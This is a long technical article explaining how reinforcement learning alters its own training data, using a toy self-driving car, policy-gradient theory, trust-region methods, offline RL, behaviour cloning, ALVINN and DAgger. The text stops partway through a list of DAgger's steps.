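# Why reinforcement learning changes its own data, and when that change is wanted

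## A car that learns to drive changes what it sees

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by acting. The program tries something, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that somebody has already collected and labelled, whereas a reinforcement learning program's actions affect which data it will learn from next.

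At the start of its training, perhaps in a simulator, a self-driving car steers badly, so its camera records many walls and ditches up close. After many attempts, the car keeps to its lane, and the camera mostly records open road and a large gap to the vehicle ahead. The training data changed because the car's steering improved.

It is harder than the car example suggests to tell whether reinforcement learning needs this change in its data or only tends to produce it. We need some terms to ask the question precisely.

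### Two ways of learning to drive

The car's *state* at any moment is its position, its speed, and the location of everything around it. The program receives only a camera image, an *observation* that leaves out much of the state. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns the observation into an *action*, such as a steering angle and a pressure on the brake. The car and its surroundings then move to the next state, and the designers' scoring rule gives a *reward*, perhaps one point for every metre of progress and minus a hundred for a collision. The loop repeats from the new state. After a crash, the simulator puts the car back at a starting point, and a new *episode* begins.

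Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the *return*, the total of the rewards to come, usually with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for slightly more than a third of an immediate one. With γ at 0, only the present reward counts, and the learner is *myopic*. For any larger γ, training can favour an action that gives less reward now but leads to a better situation. For example, braking before a bend loses a few metres of progress but keeps the car out of the ditch. Training therefore also improves the situations the car gets into.

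The supervised loop is shorter. It starts from a fixed set of pairs, each an input x and its correct answer y, such as a street photograph and the label "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The model predicts an answer, a loss function measures the error, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to reduce it. The loop then moves to the next pair, which does not depend on the prediction. If the model misses a pedestrian in photograph 500, photograph 501 is still the same. The usual theory includes this in the *i.i.d. assumption*, which holds that the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution that the learner does not influence.

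The two loops differ in how they train the learner, and either can be used for the same task. Engineers can record an expert driver, treat each camera image as x and the expert's steering as y, and fit a policy to the recordings. This is *behaviour cloning*, and the learner does not drive until training is over.

### Shifts in the data, and what causes them

*Distributional shift* is any change over time in how likely different kinds of data are to occur. In supervised learning, it can take two forms. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(x), how often each input occurs, while the right answer for each input stays the same. A pedestrian detector that starts to receive more night-time pictures meets covariate shift. *Concept shift* is a change in P(y | x), the right answer for a given input. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, the correct lane for the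 same view of a junction changed overnight.

Both kinds of shift can come from outside or from the learner itself. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift*, or ADS, for distributional shift that an algorithm's own behaviour causes. Their main example, which includes both kinds, is a program that recommends news articles and is judged by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its choices may drive some readers away, which changes the mix of readers (covariate shift). They may also change what a given reader likes to click on (concept shift).

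*Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, a 2019 workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, had already described learners with a hidden incentive to shift their own data, but it had no special term for the shift. The 2020 paper also cites earlier work on medical prediction, where a model's forecast changes the treatment patients get and therefore the outcomes it was forecasting. Performative prediction, a line of research that developed at about the same time, studies this kind of forecast. ADS is broader because it also covers learners that act without forecasting anything.

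Krueger and colleagues describe a crash predictor that is trained on summer data and then used on snowy roads. The predictor did not cause this shift, since winter would have come without it. A workable test of whether a learner caused a shift is whether the data would have shifted without the learner. If the predictor is instead connected to an alarm, and drivers who hear it brake in time, crashes become rarer in the data because of the predictor. That shift is auto-induced. It is also welcome, since the alarm was meant to reduce crashes, but many other auto-induced shifts are not.

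Most research on how driving systems handle unfamiliar conditions deals with changes the car doesn't cause, such as snow. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026), a study of vision-based driving, divides road conditions into scene (rural or urban), season, weather, time of day and the mix of vehicles, pedestrians and animals nearby. The car causes none of the first four, but it can affect the last. For example, a car driving at half the speed limit will soon have a queue behind it that it partly caused.

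### What moves when the car improves, and what stays put

The driving example looks at first as if everything changed: different pictures, different distances, different events. In fact very little did. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, give a way of taking the loop apart that makes this visible. Write s for the state, o for the observation, a for the action, s′ for the next state, r for the reward and π for the policy. The probability of one complete turn of the loop is then a product of five factors:

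p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · π(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

From left to right, the factors describe how often the car is in a given state, what the camera shows in that state, what action the policy takes, where the car ends up, and what score it gets. (The policy's factor includes s as well as o to keep the formula general, but our car has only the image.) Learning changes the third factor, π, but not the roads, the camera, the physics, or the scoring rule.

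The first factor, p(s), also changes, though indirectly. The simulator sets the state only at the start of an episode. At every later step, s is the s′ of the previous step, which depended on the action taken there. The policy's effect therefore carries over from step to step and accumulates in p(s). Averaged over a long drive, these frequencies are the policy's *visitation distribution*, the share of time it spends in each state, or in each pair of state and action.

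A toy version with two states shows how large the effect can be. Let the car be either in its lane or at the edge of the road, and let the physics be as simple as possible: a correct turn of the wheel puts the car in the lane at the next moment, and a wrong one puts it at the edge. A beginner steers wrongly 30% of the time in the lane and, being worse in trouble, 80% of the time at the edge. In the long run the moves out to the edge must balance the moves back, and so the share of time at the edge is

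0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 60%

Suppose that after training, the car errs 2% of the time in the lane and 20% of the time at the edge. The share of camera images that show the edge of the road falls to 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.8), or about 2.4%. That is about 24 images in every thousand, down from about 600 before training. The physics, the way the edge looks in an image, and the correct response to it are all the same as before.

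The shift that the car causes in its own data is mostly what supervised learning calls a covariate shift, meaning that the frequency of the inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. There are two exceptions.

Some learners choose actions and also estimate how much return to expect from each state. The correct estimate depends on how well the car will drive from then on, so it changes as the policy improves, even for a state that looks exactly the same.

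The other comes from the car's speed, which a single camera image doesn't show. A 2022 thesis from the University of Tartu, *Sõidukiirus on jaotusnihke varjatud põhjustaja* (roughly, "driving speed is a hidden cause of distribution shift"), used a self-driving toy car to study what happens when a network drives at a speed other than the one in its training data, as it may when engineers test it slowly for safety. Faster driving requires sharper turning, so the right steering angle for a picture changes with the speed. A network that takes several consecutive frames as input also receives unfamiliar sequences at a new speed. The thesis studied networks that were already trained, but the same problem applies to a car that learns by practice, because it will probably also learn to go faster. If its network receives a single picture and no speedometer reading, the right steering angle for that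 picture will change as a result of the car's own learning. Adding the speed to the input removes this concept shift, because the right angle for a given picture and speed stays the same.

Wibowo and colleagues would not call the car's progress a distributional shift. They reserve the term for cases where one of the mechanisms behind the data changes: the starting positions, the camera, the physics, the scoring, or the way the hardware carries out the policy (for instance, if engineers compress the network to fit a smaller chip). They treat changes in the data that come only from updates to the policy as consequences of learning. In their example, obstacles move one cell per step across a grid. The scene differs at every step, but there is no shift because the rule of movement stays the same. There would be a shift if the obstacles started moving at random.

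Not counting a learner's own progress as a shift is sensible for their purpose, which is to pin down what a claim of "robustness" covers. It stops anyone from mistaking a change in how the car drives for a change in the road. It would be a poor rule for asking whether reinforcement learning needs a shift, because it makes the answer no by definition. The broader usage of Krueger and colleagues leaves that question open. The two papers do not conflict on the facts, since both accept that the data change when the policy does.

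### Two claims that are easy to run together

Krueger and colleagues write that reinforcement learning typically *encourages* ADS, as a means to better performance. People who bring up the car and the ditches often mean something stronger, that the shift is indispensable. That stronger statement combines two separate claims.

The first claim is that a policy that earns a higher return must meet a different distribution of situations when it drives than a worse policy does. The comparison is between two finished policies on the same roads, however each was produced.

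The second is that a learner will not become good unless its own actions change its training data while it learns.

In the opening example both things happen at once, but they can also happen separately, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Suppose a company records a thousand hours of mediocre driving, then trains a policy on that fixed archive by trial-and-error methods without ever letting the car practise. This is *offline reinforcement learning*. The training data never change. Yet if the resulting policy is better than the recorded drivers, it will spend its time on the road differently, with fewer near misses and more open lane. The data in use would then differ from the training data, consistent with the first claim, and the case would be a counterexample to the second. Whether the policy really is better is disputed, because a mediocre archive may hold very little about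 the situations that a good driver is usually in. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning worry about this gap, and Wibowo and colleagues note that some of them call it "distributional shift".

Many learners fall between the closed archive and the car that learns only from its latest drive. They keep past experience in a *replay buffer* and train on a mixture of old and new. At any moment, such a learner has two distributions. One is the distribution of situations its current policy would produce, which is the subject of the first claim. The other is the distribution of the data it is training on, and the second claim is about how that distribution changes over time.

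A shift in the training data does not prove progress. If the designers forget to make the reward depend on getting anywhere, a car can learn to drive in tight circles, which will also drastically change what its camera records.

The word "must" also means different things in the two claims. In the first, it raises a mathematical question that can be settled with pen and paper, which is whether a better policy can leave the visitation distribution unchanged, given the definition of return. One obvious place to look for an exception is a program that picks advertisements for a stream of unrelated visitors, because its choices don't affect who turns up next. In the second claim, "must" is closer to an engineering requirement, which can hold to different degrees. A fixed supply of data might be enough if it were large and varied, or it might be enough for some tasks but not others. To find out,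 somebody has to build two identical learners, let one gather its own data as it goes, give the other a fixed or borrowed supply, and compare how well they drive.

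## Theory: why a better policy must meet different data

A short calculation shows whether a better policy must encounter different situations. The calculation is simplest for a policy that sees the whole state, so we assume for now that the car has perfect sensors.

### Return is an average over visits

Return counts later rewards for less, so the visitation distribution that goes with it counts later visits for less. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, define the *discounted visitation distribution* of a policy as

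d(s) = (1 − γ) · [P(s₀ = s) + γ P(s₁ = s) + γ² P(s₂ = s) + …]

Here P(s₁ = s) is the probability that the car is in state s after one step, and so on. The weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front makes the shares sum to one. When γ is close to 1, d(s) is close to the share of time that the car spends in s on a long drive. The share of a state and action together is d(s, a) = d(s) · π(a | s), where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s.

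The expected return J is the sum, over all steps and all pairs of state and action, of the probability of the pair at that step, times its reward, times the discount. Collecting the terms that belong to the same pair gives

J = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s, a) · r(s, a)

Return is therefore the average reward over the pairs that the policy visits, divided by 1 − γ. The designers fix r and γ, so the policy affects return only through d(s, a). If one policy has a higher return than another on the same roads, with the same starting points and scoring, their shares of state-action pairs must differ.

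The converse does not hold. Two equally quick routes to the same town give a car the same return and very different pictures.

The formula also gives a minimum size for the change. The share of time that moves from some pairs to others must be at least the rise in average reward divided by the gap between the largest and smallest rewards. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the average rises from 0.57 to 0.90, at least 33% of the car's time must go to different pairs. But if the car earns 1 for an ordinary step and loses 100 in a collision, the average can rise by 0.1 per step with a change in only 0.1% of the data. A car that stops having rare accidents has improved a great deal, but a casual look at its recordings might not show it.

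### When the states can stay the same

The proof concerns the joint distribution of states and actions. The distribution of states alone can stay the same if actions have no effect on later states. Theorists call this case a *contextual bandit*, and the program that picks advertisements for unrelated visitors is an example. A better program shows different advertisements to the same mix of visitors, so only the second factor in the product d(s) · π(a | s) changes. The program's records then contain different advertisements and more clicks.

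If the reward depends only on the state, the average over actions drops out and J becomes the average of r(s) over d(s), so a higher return requires a different state distribution d(s). *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) defines reward this way. Driving is close to this case because a designer mostly cares where the car is, how fast it is going and whether it has hit anything. The steering angle matters because of where it takes the car.

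A camera shows only part of the state. Suppose a car learns to keep its battery cool by switching on a fan at the right moment. The battery's temperature is part of the state, and its distribution changes, but the images of the road might stay the same. The theorem guarantees a change in the images only if the reward depends on something they show, as it does when the car is rewarded for staying out of ditches.

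### A car with three states

The size of the effect is easy to compute in a slightly larger version of the earlier toy car example. The car is on the road, at the edge or in the ditch. At each step it makes a steering error with probability q. An error on the road takes it to the edge, and an error at the edge takes it into the ditch. If it steers correctly, it stays on the road or returns to it. The simulator always moves it from the ditch back to the road.

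The car can be at the edge only if it has just made an error on the road, so the edge's share of time is q times the road's. It can be in the ditch only if it has just made an error at the edge, so the ditch's share is q times the edge's. The long-run shares of road, edge and ditch are therefore in the ratio 1 : q : q².

| Error probability q | Road | Edge | Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% | 29% | 1 frame in 7 |
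| 0.1 | 90% | 9% | 1 frame in 111 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 1% | 1 frame in 10,101 |

Let the reward be 1 on the road and 0 elsewhere. The average reward is then the share of time the car spends on the road, 1/(1 + q + q²), so the car can't raise it without changing what it sees. Discounting hardly changes this share. If γ is 0.99 and the car starts on the road, the discounted share for q = 0.5 is 57.5%, compared with 57.1% in the long run without discounting.

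Ditch frames become rarer much faster than errors do. Between the first row and the last, the error probability falls by a factor of 50, while the number of ditch frames per million falls by a factor of about 1,400, from about 143,000 for the beginner to about 99 for the good driver. It takes two errors in a row to reach the ditch, and a state that takes more errors to reach becomes rare even faster.

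### Why the learner need not predict the change

Training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, which are the weights in a neural network. To improve in small steps, a learner needs the *gradient*, the direction in θ in which the average reward rises fastest. The gradient looks hard to compute because changing θ changes the action probabilities, which in turn change how much time the policy spends in each state, and the learner usually has no model of how actions lead to states.

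Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved that the learner can leave the second effect out of the calculation. Their *policy gradient theorem*, for the long-run average reward, is

gradient = Σ d(s) · Σ Q(s, a) · ∂π(a | s)/∂θ

The outer sum runs over states and the inner one over actions. Q(s, a) is the *action value*, the reward the car can expect, relative to its usual average, if it takes action a in state s and then follows its current policy. The formula contains the current shares d(s) but no derivative of d(s). A version for discounted return has the same form.

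The three-state car shows how this can be right. At q = 0.5 its average reward is 4/7. Adding up the later rewards shows that an error on the road costs 6/7 of a point and an error at the edge costs 4/7. The car spends 4/7 of its time on the road and 2/7 at the edge. In the ditch, its steering makes no difference. By the theorem, lowering q by a small amount raises the average reward by

4/7 × 6/7 + 2/7 × 4/7 = 32/49 ≈ 0.65

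times that amount. Differentiating 1/(1 + q + q²) directly gives the same number. In this example the whole gain consists of a change in the shares, since the car earns reward only by being on the road. The formula needs no separate term for the change because the action values have already counted it. An error on the road costs 6/7 of a point precisely because it leads to the edge and perhaps to the ditch.

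The proof follows the same idea. A small change in θ affects the value of a state through the action taken there and through the value of the next state. The effect on the next state's value splits in the same way, and so on for later states. The result is a sum of the immediate effects at each state, weighted by how often the current policy reaches that state.

The theorem is practical because a learner can estimate the gradient by driving with its current policy and averaging over the states it meets. But this average weights each state by how often the current policy visits it. After an update, those weights are slightly out of date, so an exact estimate of the next gradient requires either a new drive or a correction to the old data.

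Most software does not follow the discounted version exactly. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that common programs store a drive and sample from it evenly, whereas the theorem for discounted return gives later states less weight. They prove that policies stored as a table still converge to the best return under this shortcut, as long as training has some chance of starting in every relevant state. For other policies, they show that the discrepancy shrinks at least in proportion to 1 − γ. Some mismatch between the data and the policy is therefore acceptable in theory, although the programs they analyse still drive with the current policy.

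### The gain depends on places the car has not been

The gradient covers very small changes. For a change of any size, the central result is the *performance difference lemma*, from Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. It uses the *advantage* A(s, a), which is the value of taking action a in state s minus the average value of what the old policy does there. In the notation of Agarwal and colleagues, the lemma is

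J(new) − J(old) = 1/(1 − γ) · average of A_old(s, a)

where the average runs over the states and actions that the *new* policy visits. To see why, imagine driving with the new policy and comparing each action with what the old policy would have done from the same spot. Each comparison assumes that the old policy takes over afterwards. Along the drive these assumptions cancel, since the value that one comparison takes for granted is the starting point of the next, and the sum of the comparisons is the full difference in return.

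*Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) gives a version for average reward, which applies directly to the three-state car. If q falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the new policy makes an error 40 percentage points less often. Each error it avoids would have lost the car 6/7 of a point on the road or 4/7 at the edge. Under the new policy, the car spends 90% of its time on the road and 9% at the edge, so the gain is 0.4 × (0.90 × 6/7 + 0.09 × 4/7), or about 0.33, which is the true rise from 0.57 to 0.90. But the learner has recordings only from the old policy, under which the car spends 57% of its time on the road and 29% at the edge. With those shares, the same sum gives 0.26.

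In that case the old data only understate the gain, but they can also make a loss look like a gain. A second toy car earns 1 point per step at normal speed, 2 points when it goes fast and −10 when it crashes. Accelerating from normal speed makes it fast, and accelerating again makes it crash. If it does not accelerate, or has just crashed, it is at normal speed on the next step. The old policy always drives at normal speed, so it earns 1 point per step.

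From normal speed, accelerating once and then returning to the old careful driving earns an extra point. Suppose the learner has correctly found this out, but its network generalizes the result to every speed, including high speed, where it has no data. Averaged over the old policy's states, the new policy appears to gain 1 point per step. When it actually drives, it cycles from normal speed to high speed to a crash and back, for an average reward of (1 + 2 − 10)/3, or about −2.3 per step. The lemma gives the correct change, about −3.3, because it averages the advantages over the new policy's states: 1 at normal speed, −11 at high speed and 0 in the crash.

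### Small steps and fresh data

One remedy is to move only part of the way. Kakade and Langford proposed *conservative policy iteration*, in which the car follows the new policy with probability α at each step and the old one otherwise. For the accelerating car, normal speed, high speed and crash then occur in the ratio 1 : α : α², the same pattern as road, edge and ditch. The average reward changes by

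(α − 11α²) / (1 + α + α²)

This is a gain if α is below 1/11 and a loss if it is above. The best α is a little over 4%, which gains about 0.02 points per step. The benefit grows in proportion to α because the car gains it in familiar states. The damage grows with α² because the car must depart from the old policy once to reach an unfamiliar state and again to do harm there. Kakade and Langford proved a general guarantee of the same form, in which the gain grows with α and the penalty for the changed states grows roughly with α².

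Mixing two policies is awkward when each is a large network. Schulman, Levine and colleagues extended the guarantee to any new policy whose action probabilities are close to the old ones. Their method, *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), maximises an estimate of the gain. They calculate this estimate using the old policy's states, deliberately ignoring the change in d(s). The estimate has the right value and slope for very small steps, but becomes unreliable as the policies move apart. The penalty in their guarantee contains the factor 4γ/(1 − γ)², which is 39,600 when γ is 0.99. Schulman and colleagues note that using this penalty as written would make the steps very small. TRPO instead limits the average KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities, which keeps the new policy inside a "trust region" around the old one. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far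 apart two probability distributions are. The limit is a practical approximation that the strict guarantee does not cover.

*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), is a simpler successor. It uses the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. When an action turned out well, the training objective stops rewarding increases in this ratio beyond a ceiling, typically 1.2. For example, if the old policy took a successful action half the time, raising its probability above 60% earns no further credit on that batch of data. When an action turned out badly, the objective stops rewarding decreases in the ratio below a matching floor of 0.8. The learner goes over the batch several times, then drives again with the updated policy to record a new batch.

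"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" tested limits on how far an update should change the probability of an action, using seven simulated robot tasks with three runs of a million steps on each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, limits of 10%, 20% and 30% averaged 0.76, 0.82 and 0.70, while training with no limit averaged −0.39. The negative average came from one task, a running robot called half-cheetah, where training without a limit left the policy far worse than random. These results are good evidence that large steps on old data are dangerous, but they don't isolate the value of fresh data, because every version collected new data between updates.

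These methods limit the change in actions, but the trouble comes from the change in states. In *Stable Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Divergence Regularization*, Touati, Zhang and colleagues (2020) argue that a small difference in actions can build up over a long drive into a large difference in where the car goes. The standard bound allows the states to shift by up to 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average change in action probabilities, or 198 times when γ is 0.99. Limiting the shift in states directly would make more sense, but measuring it normally requires driving with the new policy before deciding whether to use it. Touati and colleagues instead estimate the shift from old data with a second network and penalise it during training. In their tests on simulated control tasks, this could make training more stable and improve the final result.

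Most of today's practice builds on Kakade and Langford's work. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) calls their lemma the backbone of conservative policy iteration, TRPO and PPO, and *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) starts from the same estimate to train language models. All these methods let the learner change its own data gradually and collect new data before the old data become misleading.

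That is a reason to want fresh data, but it doesn't prove that learning requires them. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) observes that the guarantee for a single cautious step needs only data from the starting policy. A learner with a fixed dataset from that policy can therefore take one such step safely. The paper reports no known similar guarantee for methods that take many steps and evaluate each new policy using the same data.

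### The car that never reaches the open road

So far the learner has been able to reach the states that matter. Suppose instead that the car starts every episode in a car park and earns reward only on the open road, at the end of a long, winding exit. If its policy never gets through the exit, every action it tries has a value of zero, so the gradient is zero and the policy doesn't change. A zero gradient normally means that small changes can't improve the policy, but here it occurs because the policy has never earned any reward.

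Agarwal and colleagues measure this danger with the *distribution mismatch coefficient*. It is the largest value, across all states, of the share of time the best policy spends in a state divided by the probability that training starts there. For the car in the car park it is infinite, because the best policy spends time on the open road and training never starts there. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, defines the mismatch for any two distributions and notes that it is finite only if every state that occurs in the numerator's distribution also occurs in the denominator's.

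Agarwal and colleagues prove that the return of a policy stored as a table falls short of the best possible by at most the coefficient times a measure of the gradient, up to a factor of 1/(1 − γ). A tiny gradient therefore implies a nearly optimal policy if the coefficient is modest, but not necessarily if it is huge. Their bound on the number of updates that basic gradient ascent needs grows with the square of the coefficient, so a coefficient ten times larger raises the bound a hundredfold.

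The problem remains even if the car has some chance of getting through. Agarwal and colleagues analyse a chain of states whose only reward is at the far end. In each state, just one of four actions leads towards it. If the policy picks that action less than a quarter of the time in every state, the gradient shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. With a thousand states between start and goal, the gradient is below 10⁻¹¹⁹ by their formula, even though the policy is far from optimal. Kakade and Langford calculate that a learner choosing actions at random in a similar chain of 50 states would need about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal for the first time.

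Learning can also create the mismatch. In another example from Kakade and Langford, a learner moves between two states and initially spends 20% of its time in the second. It improves by staying longer in the first state, where it has found reward, but this gives it fewer chances to learn what rewards the second offers. The second state's share of time falls as low as one in ten million, and with so little data from that state, improvement stalls on a long plateau.

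A designer can often improve the coverage by choosing where episodes start. In a simulator, some can start on the open road, others at the edge and others in the exit from the car park. The car then gets data from the open road before it can drive there. If training starts in each of n states equally often, the coefficient can't exceed n. Kakade and Langford recommend spreading out the starting points in this way, and suggest using any knowledge of where a good policy goes. Other methods send the learner to explore states it has rarely visited, and Agarwal and colleagues note that some of them solve the chain in a reasonable number of steps. The difficulty is specific to methods that rely on the gradient of the return.

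The coefficient can change greatly when the two policies swap roles, as the three-state car shows. A good driver with q = 0.01 spends at most 1.7 times as much of its time in any state as a beginner with q = 0.5, but the beginner is in the ditch about 1,400 times as often as the good driver. The beginner's recordings therefore cover the good driver's situations fairly well, while the good driver's recordings contain almost nothing about ditches. That gap is one cause of the compounding errors in behaviour cloning. The beginner's good coverage depends on the toy car returning to the road after every crash, since a beginner that never left the car park would record nothing useful about motorways.

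### Learning the best policy from data that never change

If coverage is what matters, a learner might not need to produce its own data. It doesn't when there are few enough states to list in a table. For the three-state car, the table has six rows, which record what happens after correct and wrong steering on the road, at the edge and in the ditch. The car can learn from these rows without driving, no matter who recorded them.

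The learner keeps a table of action values, all zero at first. It goes through the rows again and again, and replaces each value with

reward + γ · (highest value available in the next state)

Let γ be 0.9. After the first sweep, both actions on the road have value 1 and everything else has value 0. After the second, correct steering on the road has value 1.9 and wrong steering 1.0, while at the edge correct steering has value 0.9 and wrong steering 0. The correct action now has the higher value wherever the choice matters, so the policy is already the best possible. Further sweeps move the values of correct steering towards 10 on the road and 9 at the edge, but don't change any decisions.

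The six rows stayed the same throughout. The finished policy never leaves the road, although the road made up only a third of the training data. So a better policy does meet different situations, but a learner can find it without any change in its training data. The argument would be the same if outcomes depended on chance, but each row would need many recordings so that the learner could estimate how often each outcome occurs.

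In *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction*, Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) assume only that the recorded data include the states and actions of at least one optimal policy. They treat any action missing from the data as leading to a dead end with no reward. This can make an untested policy look worse than it is, but the covered optimal policy keeps its full value and stays optimal. Their method then weights each recorded example by an estimate of how much more or less often the new policy would visit its state. In simulations of balancing a pole on a cart and choosing HIV treatment, the resulting policies did substantially better than the ones that had collected the data.

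Reweighting becomes unreliable when the archive has few examples of the relevant situations. To study a beginner from the good driver's recordings, someone would have to multiply each ditch frame by about 1,400, so the result would depend on a handful of frames. If the archive contained no ditch frames, reweighting could not supply them.

Full coverage is also impossible for a real car with a camera. Even an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each either black or white, has 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible versions, and nobody can record each of them with every steering angle. A neural network has to generalise from the images it has to those it lacks, and it can do so wrongly, as the accelerating car did when it applied a sound lesson at the wrong speed. Data from the learner's own driving expose such mistakes, because the car goes to the places where its network overestimates how well it will do. Experiments are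 needed to measure how much this matters for actual networks, including the "tandem" experiments in which one network learns from another's experience.

### The right answers move too

A fixed archive keeps the inputs the same, but the correct estimate of the return from a state still changes as the policy improves. With γ at 0.9, the expected return from the edge of the road is about 5.2 for the driver with q = 0.5 and about 8.9 for the driver with q = 0.01. Many learners train a *value network* to make this estimate, so the learner's own progress causes a concept shift in what the network must predict.

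PPO handles the shift by recomputing the targets from each new batch and refitting the value network to them. The targets also shift for the learner with six fixed rows. Its target for correct steering at the edge was 0 on the first sweep and 0.9 on the second, and it approaches 9 with more sweeps. This is easy to handle in a table, because changing one entry leaves the others unchanged. In a neural network, the same weights determine the predictions for many states, so a correction for the edge of the road can disturb the predictions for the middle.

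## Theory: supervised learning assumes the data stay put

Supervised learning theory assumes that the data do not respond to the learner. This is true for many tasks, and it makes a simple test of the finished model very informative.

### What a low test error promises

Most supervised learning is a form of *empirical risk minimisation*. The *risk* of a model f is its average loss over the whole distribution of inputs x and answers y that it will meet in use. Nobody can compute the risk directly, so training picks the model with the lowest average loss on the n examples available:

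chosen model = the f that minimises (1/n) · Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

A model can score well on its training examples by memorising them, so engineers hold some examples back and measure the error on those. Under the i.i.d. assumption, the held-out examples are a random sample of what the model will meet later, so their error rate estimates the true error rate, the one the model will have on those later examples. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the two rates differ by more than t is at most 2·exp(−2nt²), where n is the number of held-out examples. With 10,000 held-out photographs, the chance of being off by more than two percentage points is below one in a thousand, however complicated the model is.

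A pedestrian detector can satisfy the assumption, for example if a city trains it on photographs picked at random from its street cameras and later runs it on others picked the same way.

A driving policy cannot satisfy it, because the states it meets in use depend on the policy. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, write the two problems next to each other. Behaviour cloning looks for the policy π that minimises

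average of ℓ(s, π) over the *expert's* states

while the engineer wants the policy that minimises

average of ℓ(s, π) over the states that *π itself* visits

The held-out error of a cloned policy accurately estimates how often the policy would disagree with the expert while the expert is driving. To measure how often they would disagree while the policy is driving, somebody has to let the policy drive.

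The gap between the two can be large. *An Invitation to Imitation*, a chapter of the textbook *Modern Adaptive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes a program that learned to steer a video-game car from recordings of a human player. Its error on held-out recordings was close to its training error, so it had not simply memorised its examples. But the car drove off the road, even when the program learned from a much larger set of recordings.

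### How one mistake can cost a whole drive

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed how quickly such errors can add up. Suppose a drive lasts T steps and each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1. Let e be the cloned policy's error rate in the states the expert visits, averaged over the T steps. For simplicity, assume the expert always does the same thing in the same state.

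Until its first error, the clone does what the expert would do, so it stays in states that the recordings cover. The chance that the first error comes at a particular step is therefore no higher than the error rate measured for that step. Adding these chances over all the steps of the drive shows that the chance of any error is at most Te.

After the first error, the clone may be in a state that the expert never showed. In the worst case it never recovers and pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step, of which there are at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

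Te × T = T²e

One minute of driving at ten decisions a second gives T = 600, and one error in 10,000 steps gives e = 0.0001. A program that labels 600 unrelated photographs at this error rate makes 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06 errors on average, because its errors do not compound. In driving, where errors can compound, the bound is 600² × 0.0001 = 36.

The average number of steps lost per drive reaches 36 only if all the errors fall on the first step, so that 6% of drives lose all 600 steps. If the risk is the same at every step, the first error in an affected drive comes about halfway through on average, and the expected loss is about 18 steps per drive. That is still about 300 times the loss without compounding, and it also grows roughly with the square of T while errors remain rare.

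These figures improve on a road where mistakes are easy to correct, but only for a policy that can correct them. Let u be the largest extra cost that a single error can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Ross and colleagues prove that a policy with error rate e *in its own states* has an extra cost of at most uTe. If the expert can always bring the car back to the lane within five steps, u is at most 5 and the bound is 5 × 600 × 0.0001 = 0.3. Cloning doesn't guarantee this, because it controls the error rate only in the expert's states.

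### ALVINN and the shifted images

Engineers met this problem long before Ross and Bagnell published their proof. In the late 1980s, Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University built ALVINN, a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van using a 30-by-32-pixel camera image and a laser range finder. His paper *ALVINN* describes how the first version trained on 1,200 computer-generated road images from many positions and angles, then drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train later versions on real images while a person drove, but warned that the network would also need to be shown how to return to the middle of the road after a mistake.

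A careful human driver rarely strays off course, so a network trained on that driving sees few examples of how to recover. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* solved this problem by generating the missing images. From each camera image, software made 14 more by shifting the view up to 1.25 metres to the side and turning it by up to 6 degrees, as if the van had strayed. The software also changed the steering label for each new image to the turn that would bring the van back to the point the driver was heading for. The network learned a new road in about five minutes while a person drove along it at 4 miles per hour, and could then drive the van at its top speed of 20 miles per hour.

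ALVINN's training data therefore included situations that a worse driver would have got into, although nobody had driven badly. The method works when geometry determines both the new picture and the correct response. It would be much harder to create a picture of the moment after a sudden swerve in traffic, because that picture depends on how other drivers react.

### DAgger: expert labels for the learner's own mistakes

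Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a more general remedy, in which the learner makes real mistakes and the expert labels them. Their algorithm, *DAgger* (short for "dataset aggregation"), works as follows:

1. The expert drives, and the program records each state together with the expert's action.
2. Ordinary supervised learning fits a policy to these recordings.
3. The new policy drives. In each state it reaches, the expert indicates the right action, which the program records but does not carry out.
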